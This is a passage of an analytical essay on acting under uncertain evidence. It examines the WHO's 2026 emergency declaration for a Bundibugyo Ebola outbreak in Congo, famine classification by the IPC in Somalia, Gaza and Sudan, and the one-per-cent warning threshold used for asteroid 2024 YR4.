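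Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much the negative results from Bunia should have changed the probability of Ebola. Suppose the deaths made Ebola 50% likely and, as in Congo's past, one Ebola outbreak in sixteen involves a species other than Zaire. Zaire then had a probability of about 47% and another species about 3%. A run of negative GeneXpert results practically rules out Zaire, but is just as likely if the patients have Bundibugyo as if they have malaria. It should therefore cut the probability of Ebola from 50% to about 6%, while nearly doubling the probability of a species the machine cannot detect.

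Early tests for malaria, dengue, cholera, plague and several other diseases were also negative, as Akem and Oben (2026) report in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*. If those results eliminated four-fifths of the explanations other than Ebola, the probability of an undetected Ebola species rises to about 24%. The starting figures are invented, but under any reasonable ones the staff in Bunia should have kept looking, even though they were right to think Ebola less likely after the first test. Sending a few tubes to Kinshasa costs almost nothing compared with an Ebola epidemic, so even a 6% probability was far more than enough to justify it. If the laboratory had had a standing instruction to forward negative samples whenever health workers were dying of an unexplained illness, it would not have had to judge the odds.

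Akem and Oben date the first known patient's symptoms to 24 April, 20 days before INRB's result. Congo declared an outbreak one day after that result, and the WHO declared an emergency two days later. At least 20 of the 23 days between the first known symptoms and the WHO's declaration passed before anyone had a positive test. The delay in detection was longer than that, because the first known patient was a health worker who had presumably caught the virus from someone else. Internal WHO documents seen by Reuters refer to "a critical four-week detection gap". Modelling cited by Akande and colleagues suggests that the virus may have passed from animals to people two or three months before INRB identified it.

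### Ten confirmed cases

Tedros declared the PHEIC early on Sunday 17 May. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers from Congo with no apparent link had also tested positive within 24 hours of each other in Kampala, the Ugandan capital.

The numbers were still unsettled. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, was reporting 13 confirmed cases in Congo on 16 May, according to MIA's *Ebola in the DRC* (2026). The WHO's statement at first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, in someone who had returned from Ituri. The WHO corrected the statement later the same day because INRB's confirmatory test had come back negative. An Ebola patient in Congo's capital would have been alarming, but the declaration did not depend on one. The WHO still had independent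 evidence from the deaths in Ituri and from the Kampala cases, which had already shown international spread.

In the most unusual part of its statement, the WHO gave "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the virus and how far it had spread as one reason for calling the event extraordinary. Ignorance alone is a poor reason to declare an emergency, since a body that knows nothing would then always have to declare one. But the WHO also gave reasons to think that the outbreak was much larger than its counts showed.

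One of these was that 8 of the first 13 samples tested positive. When health workers test widely, most samples from people with fever are negative, so a high share of positives suggests that many infected people have not been tested. The sample was small and probably drawn from the sickest people, but the Kampala cases also suggested many undetected infections. If, say, one infected person in 200 travelled to Kampala, two unconnected cases there would suggest about 400 in Congo. Suspected cases were also rising, and people were dying in clusters across several health zones.

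Later estimates support this reasoning. Neither the confirmed nor the suspected count on 17 May measured the size of the outbreak. The confirmed count was a minimum. Modelling from Imperial College London, which Akem and Oben cite, put the number of cases in Congo by that date at roughly 400 to 800 and did not exclude more than 1,000. The suspected count was a rough list of people to test, and it included people with other illnesses. By 27 May only 19% of the samples analysed had tested positive, and officials later cut the suspected total sharply, as Health Policy Watch's *Sharp decline in number of suspected Ebola Bundibugyo virus cases* describes.

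The WHO also cited uncertainty under the third PHEIC criterion, arguing that countries needed to coordinate partly "to understand the extent of the outbreak". It was declaring an emergency partly to obtain evidence that a more cautious body would have wanted first, as half of the COVID-19 committee did in January 2020. This approach makes sense when the missing information is expensive to collect and nobody will pay for it without an emergency declaration, as was largely the case in Ituri. It would make much less sense if a single telephone call or laboratory test could settle the question by the next morning.

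### Declaring without a committee

Tedros told reporters on 20 May that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee (WHO (2026)). Article 12 of the International Health Regulations allows a declaration in that order. Under its second paragraph, if the affected country agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee for advice on recommendations. If the Director-General and the country still disagree after 48 hours, the committee has to consider whether there is an emergency.

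The fast route therefore depends on the affected governments' cooperation. Tedros had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and he thanked both countries in his statement for their frankness about the risk. The WHO could not have counted on such frankness in 2014, when Guinea was reporting only its confirmed cases.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, the higher level that governments had added in 2024. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records no dissent. The committee's agreement only weakly confirms the original decision. Congo had 51 confirmed cases by 20 May, so the committee had better evidence than Tedros had used, and its members would have found it awkward to reject an emergency that had already been publicly declared.

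Declaring the emergency before the committee met saved about two days. If the outbreak was doubling every ten days, it would have grown by about 15% in that time, which matters but could not have decided the outcome. The immediate drawback was also small. The formal recommendations did not appear until 22 May, but the declaration contained interim advice. The decision may have a larger effect on future emergencies. In 2014, WHO officials feared that even convening a committee would look hostile, and in 2019 and 2020 Tedros waited for committees to agree. He has now shown that a Director-General can act first. But a successor could do the same on much weaker evidence, or to please a powerful government, and leave the committee to object afterwards.

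Tedros had already gone against a committee once, in 2022, over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox that was spreading in countries with no previous outbreaks. At its first meeting the committee noted that few patients were severely ill. Its members disagreed, and it advised against a PHEIC. They again failed to reach a consensus in July, and Tedros declared a PHEIC anyway. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) calls this the first time a Director-General overruled a committee. He had heard the committee's objections before making that decision, but in 2026 he acted before the committee had met.

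Their study examines 101 committee statements on ten events from April 2009 to November 2023, extending the work of Mullen and colleagues, whose analysis ended in early 2020. It finds the same inconsistency. The committee on H1N1 influenza, for example, did not describe the event as extraordinary when it recommended a PHEIC in 2009, but later supported ending it because the event was no longer extraordinary. Committees also cited the need to attract or keep the world's attention, both for Ebola in 2019 and late in the COVID-19 pandemic, although attention is not one of the criteria.

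Hemmat and colleagues also find some improvement. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 words afterwards. The mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria in substance, but the statement that ended the mpox emergency in May 2023 did not discuss them in the same way. The study is limited because one researcher did the coding and used only published statements, and a longer statement is not necessarily clearer. Its main recommendation is that the WHO adopt a standard interpretation of the criteria. The declaration of 17 May 2026 was made before the committee met, but it addressed each criterion separately and gave evidence for each.

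### Six months of spread

The epidemic became the second largest Ebola outbreak on record, after the one in West Africa. Government data published on 26 November showed 12,021 confirmed cases and 5,904 deaths in Congo, according to The Straits Times' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. By 2 December, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put the totals at 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, in eight provinces. The official death toll is probably too low. It leaves out anyone who died without a test, and a Reuters analysis of satellite images suggested that many more people had died in two of the worst-hit areas.

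The table combines early figures from Akem and Oben with later WHO counts, including one in its bulletin on the position at 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Confirmed deaths | New cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | 4 | – |
| 27 May | 125 | 17 | 11 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 62 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 75 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 67 |

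The early rise in cases partly reflects laboratories catching up on testing. New cases have appeared at a fairly steady rate since late August, so the response has stopped the epidemic from doubling every few weeks but has not made it shrink.

Uganda did far better, with 20 confirmed cases, most of them imported, and two deaths. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praises its government for controlling the virus rapidly, but expresses "grave concern" about Congo. Uganda was also quick to say its outbreak was over. The convention is to wait 42 days after the last case, twice the longest usual incubation period. *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* dates the end to 28 July, before the 42 days had passed. Akande and colleagues report that the WHO declared the outbreak over on 25 August, after the full wait.

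allAfrica's *WHO Defends Uganda's Early End to Ebola Outbreak* (2026) quotes no new evidence for ending early. The WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, argued that people should judge Uganda's response by its success in containing the outbreak. That is a fair way to judge the response as a whole, but as a defence of the early announcement it comes close to outcome bias. Ending an emergency is also a decision on incomplete evidence, and an undetected case could have made the same decision look reckless.

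### Why Congo's outbreak grew

Uganda and Congo faced the same virus under the same PHEIC, and neither had a vaccine, so the declaration cannot explain why their results were so different. Uganda had far fewer cases at the start and found them sooner. Its first patient sought care in Kampala on 11 May and died on the 14th, and a stored sample tested positive the next day. By late May, Uganda was following about 48 contacts per confirmed case, while Congo had listed 21 per case. But Uganda's responders were also working in a peaceful capital city, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from early detection.

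Rough arithmetic suggests that the delay in identifying the virus mattered a good deal. Suppose the outbreak was doubling every ten days and had reached 400 to 800 cases by 17 May. If a laboratory had identified Bundibugyo on 30 April, two weeks sooner, the same response would have started with about 150 to 300 cases. Responders would have had far fewer contacts to trace and probably fewer towns to cover. Tedros had this in mind when he said in the early weeks that the outbreak "had a big head start".

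The head start cannot explain everything that followed, though. By mid-November responders had brought most of the early centres under control, including Mongbwalu and Rwampara, according to a joint statement by the United Nations and Africa CDC in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The virus had spread undetected for longest in those places. The epidemic kept growing because it reached new areas, many of them after the declaration, and responders there did not find cases early enough either. Only 15% of new cases in November were already known contacts of a patient. Among the patients whom the medical charity MSF treated in Ituri, the share was 9%.

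The lack of a vaccine is probably another large part of the explanation. In the 2018 to 2020 outbreak, responders worked in the same two provinces under similar conditions, but they had a vaccine. That outbreak killed more than 2,200 people in nearly two years, whereas this one killed more than 6,200 in under seven months. But the two outbreaks also differed in how long the virus spread undetected and how much foreign aid was available, so the difference in deaths does not measure the vaccine's effect. Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* reports that vaccination of contacts with an experimental vaccine began only on 30 November.

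Conflict made the response harder. Fighting had displaced over 100,000 people in Ituri in the months around the declaration, and on 21 May somebody set fire to two treatment tents at Rwampara's hospital while six patients were receiving care. Kapila looked for an estimate of how many cases the conflict caused and concluded that nobody can work out each cause's share from public data. One study of the 2018 outbreak found that violence had seriously disrupted the response, while another found no significant short-term link between the number of conflict events and the spread of the virus. The closest estimate Kapila found was for a cholera outbreak, with 12% of it attributed to conflict.

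The evidence on aid cuts is also mixed. International health aid fell by 21% in 2025, mainly because the United States cut its contribution by 67%, according to Akande and colleagues. An International Rescue Committee coordinator in Congo told Reuters that the cuts had weakened disease surveillance and left Ituri with almost no protective equipment. *The cost of blind spots*, a paper on the closure of the American aid agency USAID, treats the outbreak as an example of this problem. More money might well have bought better surveillance and prompt shipment of samples, but it would not have made a Zaire cartridge detect Bundibugyo. By November, critics complained less about the amount of money than about where it went. MSF said that responders had "empty hands and empty pockets" despite vast sums for the response (The Rio Times, *Congo Ebola Deaths Pass 6,000 as Cases Climb*, 2026). Jean Kaseya,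 the head of Africa CDC, called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure" (The Rio Times, *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases*, 2026).

### What a fast declaration was worth

The WHO was clearly right to declare an emergency on 17 May, given the evidence it had. It had good reason to think that hundreds of people were infected with a virus that had killed at least a quarter of patients in earlier outbreaks and had already crossed a border. Concluding from 6,000 deaths that the declaration was a mistake, or even that it was useless, would be outcome bias. Whether it saved many lives is much harder to say, because we can't observe what would have happened in Congo if the WHO had waited a month.

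Some of the declaration's benefits can be traced. On 26 May the WHO reopened its procedure for approving emergency diagnostic tests, which exists mainly for PHEICs, and on 2 July it listed the first test for Bundibugyo. Congo went from one site that could detect the virus to 19 laboratories, which together processed more than 3,000 tests a day. Not all of this resulted from the declaration. Africa CDC declared its own continental emergency on 18 May and recommended four tests on 22 May, and manufacturers had started adapting their products as soon as INRB published the virus's genetic sequence.

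The harms earlier committees had feared also appeared. The WHO advised every country against restricting travel, but the United States barred people who had been in Congo in the previous 21 days from commercial flights to America. Africa CDC criticised the United States for also keeping restrictions on Uganda after the outbreak there had ended. As in 2014, nobody can tell how much governments were reacting to the declaration and how much to the disease.

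The nearest thing to a formal review so far comes from a group of scientists advising Africa CDC, which reported four months after the agency's own declaration. The group's findings, given in allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency*, concern the state of the epidemic and not the decisions of May. A later review could usefully separate the delay in detecting an outbreak from the delay in declaring an emergency once it is known, because a body can respond within days of the first positive test and still be weeks late. In 2014 the WHO knew about the outbreak for months before it declared. When it declared in 2026, only ten cases had been confirmed, but the outbreak was probably already dozens of times larger than that.

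On 22 May, the WHO recommended that countries bordering an affected one treat a cluster of unexplained deaths as a health emergency and investigate it within 24 hours, without waiting for a laboratory to identify the cause. Under that rule, the deaths of the four health workers in Mongbwalu would have been enough to start an emergency response on 5 May, nine days before the first positive test.

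## Famine classification when surveys cannot be done

The international standard for famine requires far more evidence than the WHO's 2026 advice on unexplained deaths. To fully confirm a famine, analysts must show that families have almost no food, that many children are dangerously thin and that people are already dying in large numbers. Most modern famines happen in wars, where survey teams often cannot reach the hungriest people and whoever controls the roads may have reasons to keep the teams out.

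### Three thresholds

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and governments, has graded hunger since 2004. Its scale is a tiered alarm with five phases, in which phase 3 is a crisis, phase 4 an emergency and phase 5 a famine. According to IPC (2025), an area is in famine when three things are true:

- at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food;
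- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day because of hunger.

The third threshold counts deaths from disease in malnourished people as well as outright starvation. In a district of a million people, it is reached at 200 deaths a day, or about 6,000 a month.

The usual test for malnutrition compares a child's weight with the normal weight for that height. Where nobody can weigh and measure a proper sample of children, health workers can put a tape around the upper arm instead, and count a child as malnourished if the arm measures less than 125 mm around. This test has a lower threshold, 15% of children, because it usually identifies fewer of them as malnourished. But according to the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), a rate above 15% could mean either phase 4 or phase 5. Analysts must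 choose between them by looking at food, disease and how the two tests compare locally.

### Who decides, and on how much evidence

A team of analysts from several agencies first classifies each area by consensus. If the analysts find a famine or cannot agree whether there is one, the IPC calls in its Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent experts in hunger and nutrition. The IPC's central office or one of its partner organisations can also request a review, so a government cannot prevent one just by blocking consensus. Like a PHEIC, a famine classification works mostly by getting attention, and it does not legally oblige anyone to send food or let it through.

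The committee can confirm a famine on incomplete evidence. According to FEWS NET (2025), an American-funded famine early warning network, "famine with reasonable evidence" requires direct evidence for two of the three thresholds, and analysts infer the third from other information. The IPC introduced this level in 2019, originally as "famine likely", for places that surveyors could not reach.

"Risk of famine" is a weaker warning than a famine projection, which analysts make when they think famine is the most likely outcome. IPC's *Risk of Famine* reserves the term for cases where famine is not the most likely outcome but could happen in a realistic worst case. Food aid costs little compared with the deaths it can prevent, so under the cost–loss rule a risk of famine would usually justify sending it.

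Famine classifications based on full evidence have become unusual. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* counts the Gaza finding of August 2025 as only the fifth famine classification since the IPC began. A World Peace Foundation table of cases (2025) lists Somalia in 2011 and two counties of South Sudan in 2017 as full classifications, and Pibor in South Sudan in 2020, Darfur in 2024 and Gaza in 2025 as famines with reasonable evidence.

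### Somalia, 2011

The UN declared a famine in southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. According to an essay by Roblin, forecasters had predicted it almost a year earlier, which left time to prevent it cheaply. Checchi and Robinson (2013) later estimated that there were about 258,000 more deaths than normal between October 2010 and April 2012, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000, as summarised in ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*. About 133,000 of the dead were children under five. Deaths had begun to rise in late 2010, well before relief efforts began.

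People often repeat that half of these deaths came before the declaration, and the monthly figures make that plausible. FEWS NET (2013) reports a peak of about 30,000 excess deaths a month between May and August 2011, which implies roughly 80,000 from the start of May to the declaration on 20 July. To reach half, another 49,000 people would have had to die between October and April, or about 7,000 a month.

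In UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013), Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, accepted that "we could have done more before famine was declared". That is a criticism of the response, which did not have to wait for a declaration. The Independent's *Somalia* reported something slightly different, that the UN had admitted its late declaration cost lives.

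Tony Burns, who ran operations for a large Somali aid organisation, blamed the UN for declaring the famine late. He told Marketplace's *Report estimates 260,000 died in Somalia famine* (2013) that the UN had delayed for political reasons, fearing that the Islamist group al-Shabab would seize the relief supplies. The UN's humanitarian office declined to comment. Burns's explanation is possible, but there are no leaked memos to support it, as there are for the WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014.

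A famine declaration that depends on deaths comes late, even if it is made promptly. People who run short of food first live off their own fat and muscle, so death rates can stay fairly low for weeks or months while the survivors weaken. In *Rethinking current famine classification*, de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey note that rations in the Dutch famine of 1944–45 fell below 1,500 calories a day three months before deaths rose. They suggest monitoring the weight of newborn babies, which fell by about 300 grams in that famine and would give an earlier warning.

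Surveys add to the lag because interviewers ask families about deaths over a past period. Suppose the death rate doubles every month and a survey covers the last three months. The survey's average will be about 42% of the current rate. By the time that average reaches the threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day, the true rate will be almost 5, and it will have passed the threshold more than five weeks earlier.

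### Gaza, August 2025

The IPC Famine Review Committee had reviewed Gaza four times before it found a famine there. In March 2024 it called famine "imminent" in the north and expected it by May (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2024), but it did not later confirm one. In the summer of 2025 analysts found conditions worse than before. They could not determine whether enough people were dying in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, for a famine classification, so they left that question to the committee. On 22 August the committee announced famine with reasonable evidence in the governorate and projected that it would spread to two governorates further south by the end of September.

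| Threshold | Evidence for Gaza Governorate | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of households with an extreme lack of food | Telephone survey in July: 36% reported very severe hunger | Measured |
| 15% of children malnourished by arm circumference | Screening of children at clinics and aid programmes: above 15% and rising | Measured, but not in a random sample |
| 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day | No survey covering July and August | Inferred |

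Israel called the report "deeply flawed" and asked the IPC to retract it, according to Reuters (2025). Its detailed case is in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), published by Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the military body that manages civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories. The document disputes the evidence for every threshold and accuses committee members of political bias.

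On hunger, Israel pointed out that a second survey in July had put the figure at 12%, well below the threshold. The first survey reached 504 households in the governorate and the second 350, so chance alone cannot explain the 24-point gap between them. The committee preferred the first because it used more measures of hunger, which tended to agree with one another, and because the same team had been collecting data since late 2023. Those are decent reasons, but they do not explain why the results differed so much. The committee recommended investigating the difference and checking that the organisations were using the same Arabic translation of the questions.

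The IPC's 15% threshold for malnutrition measured by arm circumference has been in its manual since 2019, and the committee had used it in South Sudan and Sudan before Gaza. Some critics wrongly claimed that the IPC had halved its threshold from 30% especially for Gaza. Even a hostile opinion piece in The Jewish Chronicle accepts that the figure was not new.

The more serious objection concerns how 15% by tape relates to 30% by weight and height. The committee relied on surveys from elsewhere in the Middle East, in which the rate by weight was typically 1.9 times the rate by tape. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives about 16%, close to the standard threshold. Israel calculated a ratio of 1.3 from the same research, which would put the threshold at 23%. In December the committee replied in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (IPC Famine Review Committee,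 2025) that there are several ways to calculate the ratio and that dividing one median by the other gives 1.9. If the choice of method matters that much with only nine surveys, neither side can be confident about exactly where the threshold should be. The Jewish Chronicle piece adds that before the war the tape had identified more children in Gaza than weight had, about 4% against 0.8%. But such low rates in a well-fed population are a poor guide to how the two tests would compare in a starving one.

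Israel also argued that the malnutrition rate had not reached even 15%. Screening of more than 15,700 children in July gave an average of 12.2%. But the committee had estimated that malnutrition was doubling about every four weeks. At that speed, an average of 12.2% for July would mean about 8% at the start of the month and 17.5% at the end, crossing 15% around the 25th. Whether the rate passed 15% in July therefore depends on whether it was rising, which the monthly average does not show. Israel analysed the July data and found that the rate fell between the first and second halves of the month.

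The committee made the report's most important trend harder to check than it should have been. According to Israel, the IPC acknowledged on 30 August that the figures in the report's annex were not the ones behind its graphs, which came from a larger dataset received on 12 August. The committee later explained that aid groups update the database almost daily and that it had asked for the data in half-month periods. It called the resulting differences minor, which may be true, but readers could not have reproduced the trend from the original report.

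Both sides accept that the screened children were not a random sample, but they disagree about which way this biased the results. Parents may be more likely to bring in a thin child, which would make the rate too high. But many screenings left out children already in treatment, and many of the screened children were receiving extra food that other children did not get, which would make the rate too low. The committee judged that, on balance, the true rate was higher than the screening showed.

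The inference about deaths was the weakest part of the finding. Gaza Governorate had roughly 945,000 people, so the threshold corresponds to about 190 deaths a day. By mid-August the health ministry was reporting about six deaths a day from malnutrition in the whole Gaza Strip. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the threshold also includes people who die of infections they would have survived if well fed. The committee argued, reasonably, that the ministry was missing deaths at home and recording some malnourished patients as dying of their wounds. But to meet the threshold, the true toll in the governorate would still have to be more than thirty times the official count for the whole Strip, and the committee published no estimate that large. It relied on expert judgement that deaths must follow such a steep rise in malnutrition.

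De Zwarte and colleagues would blame the threshold. Before the war, fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza, which had a young population and decent hospitals. The death rate there would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the famine threshold, while a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough in rural Somalia or South Sudan. If they are right, Gaza could have had mass starvation without meeting the IPC's definition. That is a good argument for changing the definition, but it is weaker support for the committee's claim that Gaza had already met it.

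A ceasefire began in October 2025, and by December the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine. This does not mean the earlier famine classification was wrong, because a famine can end, and the committee stated that month that all its classifications since December 2023 stood as published. De Zwarte and colleagues, however, describe the change as a retraction.

Israel treats the famine projected for spring 2024 as a false alarm. The committee describes a cycle in which restrictions on supplies made hunger worse, the IPC issued a warning, more food came in and conditions improved until the next restrictions. It argues that a projection has succeeded if it prompts enough aid to prevent a famine. This is right in principle, but the same argument could excuse any forecast that fails. Reviewers should check each time whether deliveries increased after the warning, and whether the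 increase was large enough to have prevented a famine.

### Sudan and the warnings of 2026

Sudan's war has produced the other recent famine. In July 2024 the committee found famine with reasonable evidence in Darfur, when 755,000 people across the country were in phase 5, according to the World Peace Foundation (2024). That December, Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC just before the committee reported that famine had spread. Action Against Hunger's *What is famine?* reports that by November 2025 two areas were in famine and 20 more were at risk. According to Zawya's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026), 2025 was the first year in which the annual Global Report on Food Crises recorded famines in two separate places, Sudan and Gaza.

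Many of the IPC's warnings in 2026 have been about the risk of famine. WFP, FAO and UNICEF's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) put the number of Sudanese in phase 3 or worse at nearly 19.5 million in May. In September the IPC warned of a new risk in Somalia, where floods had worsened a severe food crisis (IPC's *Somalia*). By late November Sudan had 13 areas at risk, according to Mediafax's *Avertisment ONU*, a Romanian summary of an Associated Press report. In two camps for displaced people in Darfur's Jebel Marra mountains, malnutrition had passed the famine threshold. One threshold is not enough to classify a famine, so without evidence on food and deaths the camps could be in famine and remain unclassified.

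*UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) lists Yemen with Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia and northern Nigeria as the places facing the gravest threats. But the Houthi-held areas of Yemen have had no recent assessment. Funding shortages are making such gaps more common. *More than 266 million people face acute food insecurity, conflict main driver* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that the latest global count of hungry people stayed steady partly because it covered fewer countries.

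### Who controls the evidence

De Zwarte and colleagues argue that when famine thresholds depend on surveys, treating anything short of the full criteria as "not famine" encourages authorities to restrict or manipulate data. Co-author Alex de Waal, a historian of famine, told the BBC that Israel "won't permit humanitarian data collection and then complains about the quality of the data". Aid organisations had planned a full household survey during the ceasefire of January to March 2025, but the fighting resumed before they could carry it out.

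The committee judged conditions in North Gaza to be similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse. But it left the area unclassified, even though it may have been the hungriest, because the telephone survey had reached only 94 households and there were no usable measurements of children. With Ebola in 2026, the WHO treated signs of undetected cases as a reason to declare an emergency, but under the IPC's rules, missing evidence is not a reason to classify a famine.

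A blocked survey is evidence of famine if authorities are keener to hide bad results than good ones, but the evidence is weak because fighting also closes roads where nobody has anything to hide. Suppose analysts give a district a 30% chance of being in famine before they learn that it is closed, and that surveyors are kept out of 90% of districts in famine but only 60% of similar districts that are not. By Bayes' rule, the closure raises the probability to about 39%. That could justify sending more food, but it is far too low to declare a famine.

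The case for strict evidence is that a famine classification has little power beyond its credibility. If experts could infer two of the three thresholds, governments would find it easier to dismiss the result as opinion. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, already argues that the IPC's guidelines leave ample room for political preferences. It notes that the stakes go beyond aid because the allegation of deliberate starvation is central to the cases against Israel and its prime minister in international courts. A wrong classification in Gaza could damage the credibility of the next one in Sudan, where fewer people would be following closely enough to judge the evidence themselves.

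A strict definition of famine would do less harm if donors did not wait for the word "famine". After Somalia, the aid specialist Jeremy Konyndyk told Marketplace that relief should not wait until a declaration is made or even imminent. The committee made the same argument about Gaza in March 2024. Donors could agree to pay for a large response at phase 4, or when analysts report that they cannot get into an area where they believe people are starving. The IPC could then keep its strict definition for the record and for the courts.

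This would work best where the main problem is a lack of money. In Gaza the main obstacle was that Israel controlled what entered, and extra funding could not open a closed crossing. A classification could help only by persuading Israel to let more food in, either directly or through governments with influence over it. Weak evidence on deaths made that harder, although a government determined to reject the finding would probably have rejected better evidence too. In such cases the most useful change may be to publish the evidence for each threshold separately, with the committee's estimate of how likely it is that the threshold has been passed. It would then be harder to use doubts about the inference on deaths to dismiss the evidence of hunger.

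## Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the one per cent rule

Unlike famine thresholds, which measure harm that has already happened, the threshold for asteroids is a probability that astronomers can calculate years before a possible impact. In essence, they find all the orbits that agree with an asteroid's measured positions and work out what share end in a collision. In January 2025 such a calculation led to the first formal asteroid warning to the world's governments. The chance of an impact in 2032 rose for more than seven weeks, peaked at 3.1%, and was practically zero five days later.

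### Three thresholds

Two international groups coordinate the response to asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories with the centres that compute orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), chaired by the European Space Agency (ESA), brings together the space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out the recommended actions and when to take them.

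| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns of a possible impact | above 1% | above 10 m | no limit |
| Planning begins for emergency measures on the ground | above 10% | above 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning options for a space mission | above 1% | above 50 m | within 50 years |

If astronomers know only an asteroid's brightness, they use a brightness limit instead of each size limit. IAWN sends its warning to SMPAG and to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passes it to member states. The warning means that something may need attention, and is much weaker than an emergency declaration.

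SMPAG describes the 1% figure as a compromise between alarmism and warning too late, and as a number that people and governments can understand. It did not derive the figure from costs and losses, and the threshold does not change with the asteroid's size. A 600-metre asteroid has about a thousand times the mass of a 60-metre one, yet a 0.9% chance of it hitting Earth would not require a warning, while a 1.1% chance of an impact by an 11-metre rock would. But sending a notice takes little effort, so a low and simple threshold is reasonable, and the centres already publish their estimates for smaller probabilities.

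The Torino scale, which astronomers use to explain the danger of an impact to the public, does take an asteroid's size into account. It runs from 0 to 10, and the top three levels are for collisions that are certain. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1, usually briefly. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and it warrants public and official attention if the encounter is less than ten years away.

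### From 0.05% to 3.1% and back

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) gives the fullest account of the episode. On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. Three centres, run by NASA, ESA and an Italian group called NEODyS, soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated from its brightness that it was 40 to 90 metres across. An impact by an asteroid at the larger end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 km away, according to IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025).

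| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | First estimates after discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA's estimate |
| 27 January | 1.2% | The three centres agree that it has passed 1%, and it reaches Torino level 3 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies SMPAG and the UN |
| About 6 February | 1.9% | Observations continue on larger telescopes |
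| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 21 February | below 1% | IAWN keeps watching to confirm the fall |
| 23 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear the next day |

NASA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1%. On the same day, ESA's centre estimated 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%, because each weighs the observations differently. Borzych dates the fall below 1% to 20 February, a day earlier than IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) does. The final estimate was 1 in 26,000, with no significant chance of an impact over the next century.

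After measurements ruled out an impact on Earth, the asteroid could still hit the Moon on the same day. *NASA rules out chance of lunar asteroid impact in 2032* (Feller, 2026) reports that the chance of a lunar impact rose from 1.7% to 3.8% and then to 4.3%. The last increase came after the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid's position in May 2025. By then, Webb had also narrowed the estimate of its size to about 60 metres. After that the asteroid was too faint to see, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again.

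According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, an international team found two narrow opportunities for Webb to look for the asteroid sooner, in February 2026. Webb detected it on the 18th and the 26th, and on 5 March NASA ruled out a lunar impact. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* predicts that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. News reports gave 21,200 km, which is the distance from the Moon's surface.

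### Why the probability rose before it fell

Suppose the measurements so far show only that the asteroid will cross Earth's orbit somewhere along a line 1,000,000 km long, with every point equally likely. Earth is 12,742 km across, so the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. New measurements then shorten the line to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If further measurements shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

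Before the line of the asteroid's possible positions was shortened, there was a 40% chance that Earth would still be on it, which would raise the estimated odds of an impact to 3.2%, and a 60% chance that Earth would not, which would lower them to zero. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, is 1.3%, the same as the old estimate. The doubling of the odds that newspapers reported therefore did not mean that the danger was growing or that the earlier forecast had been wrong.

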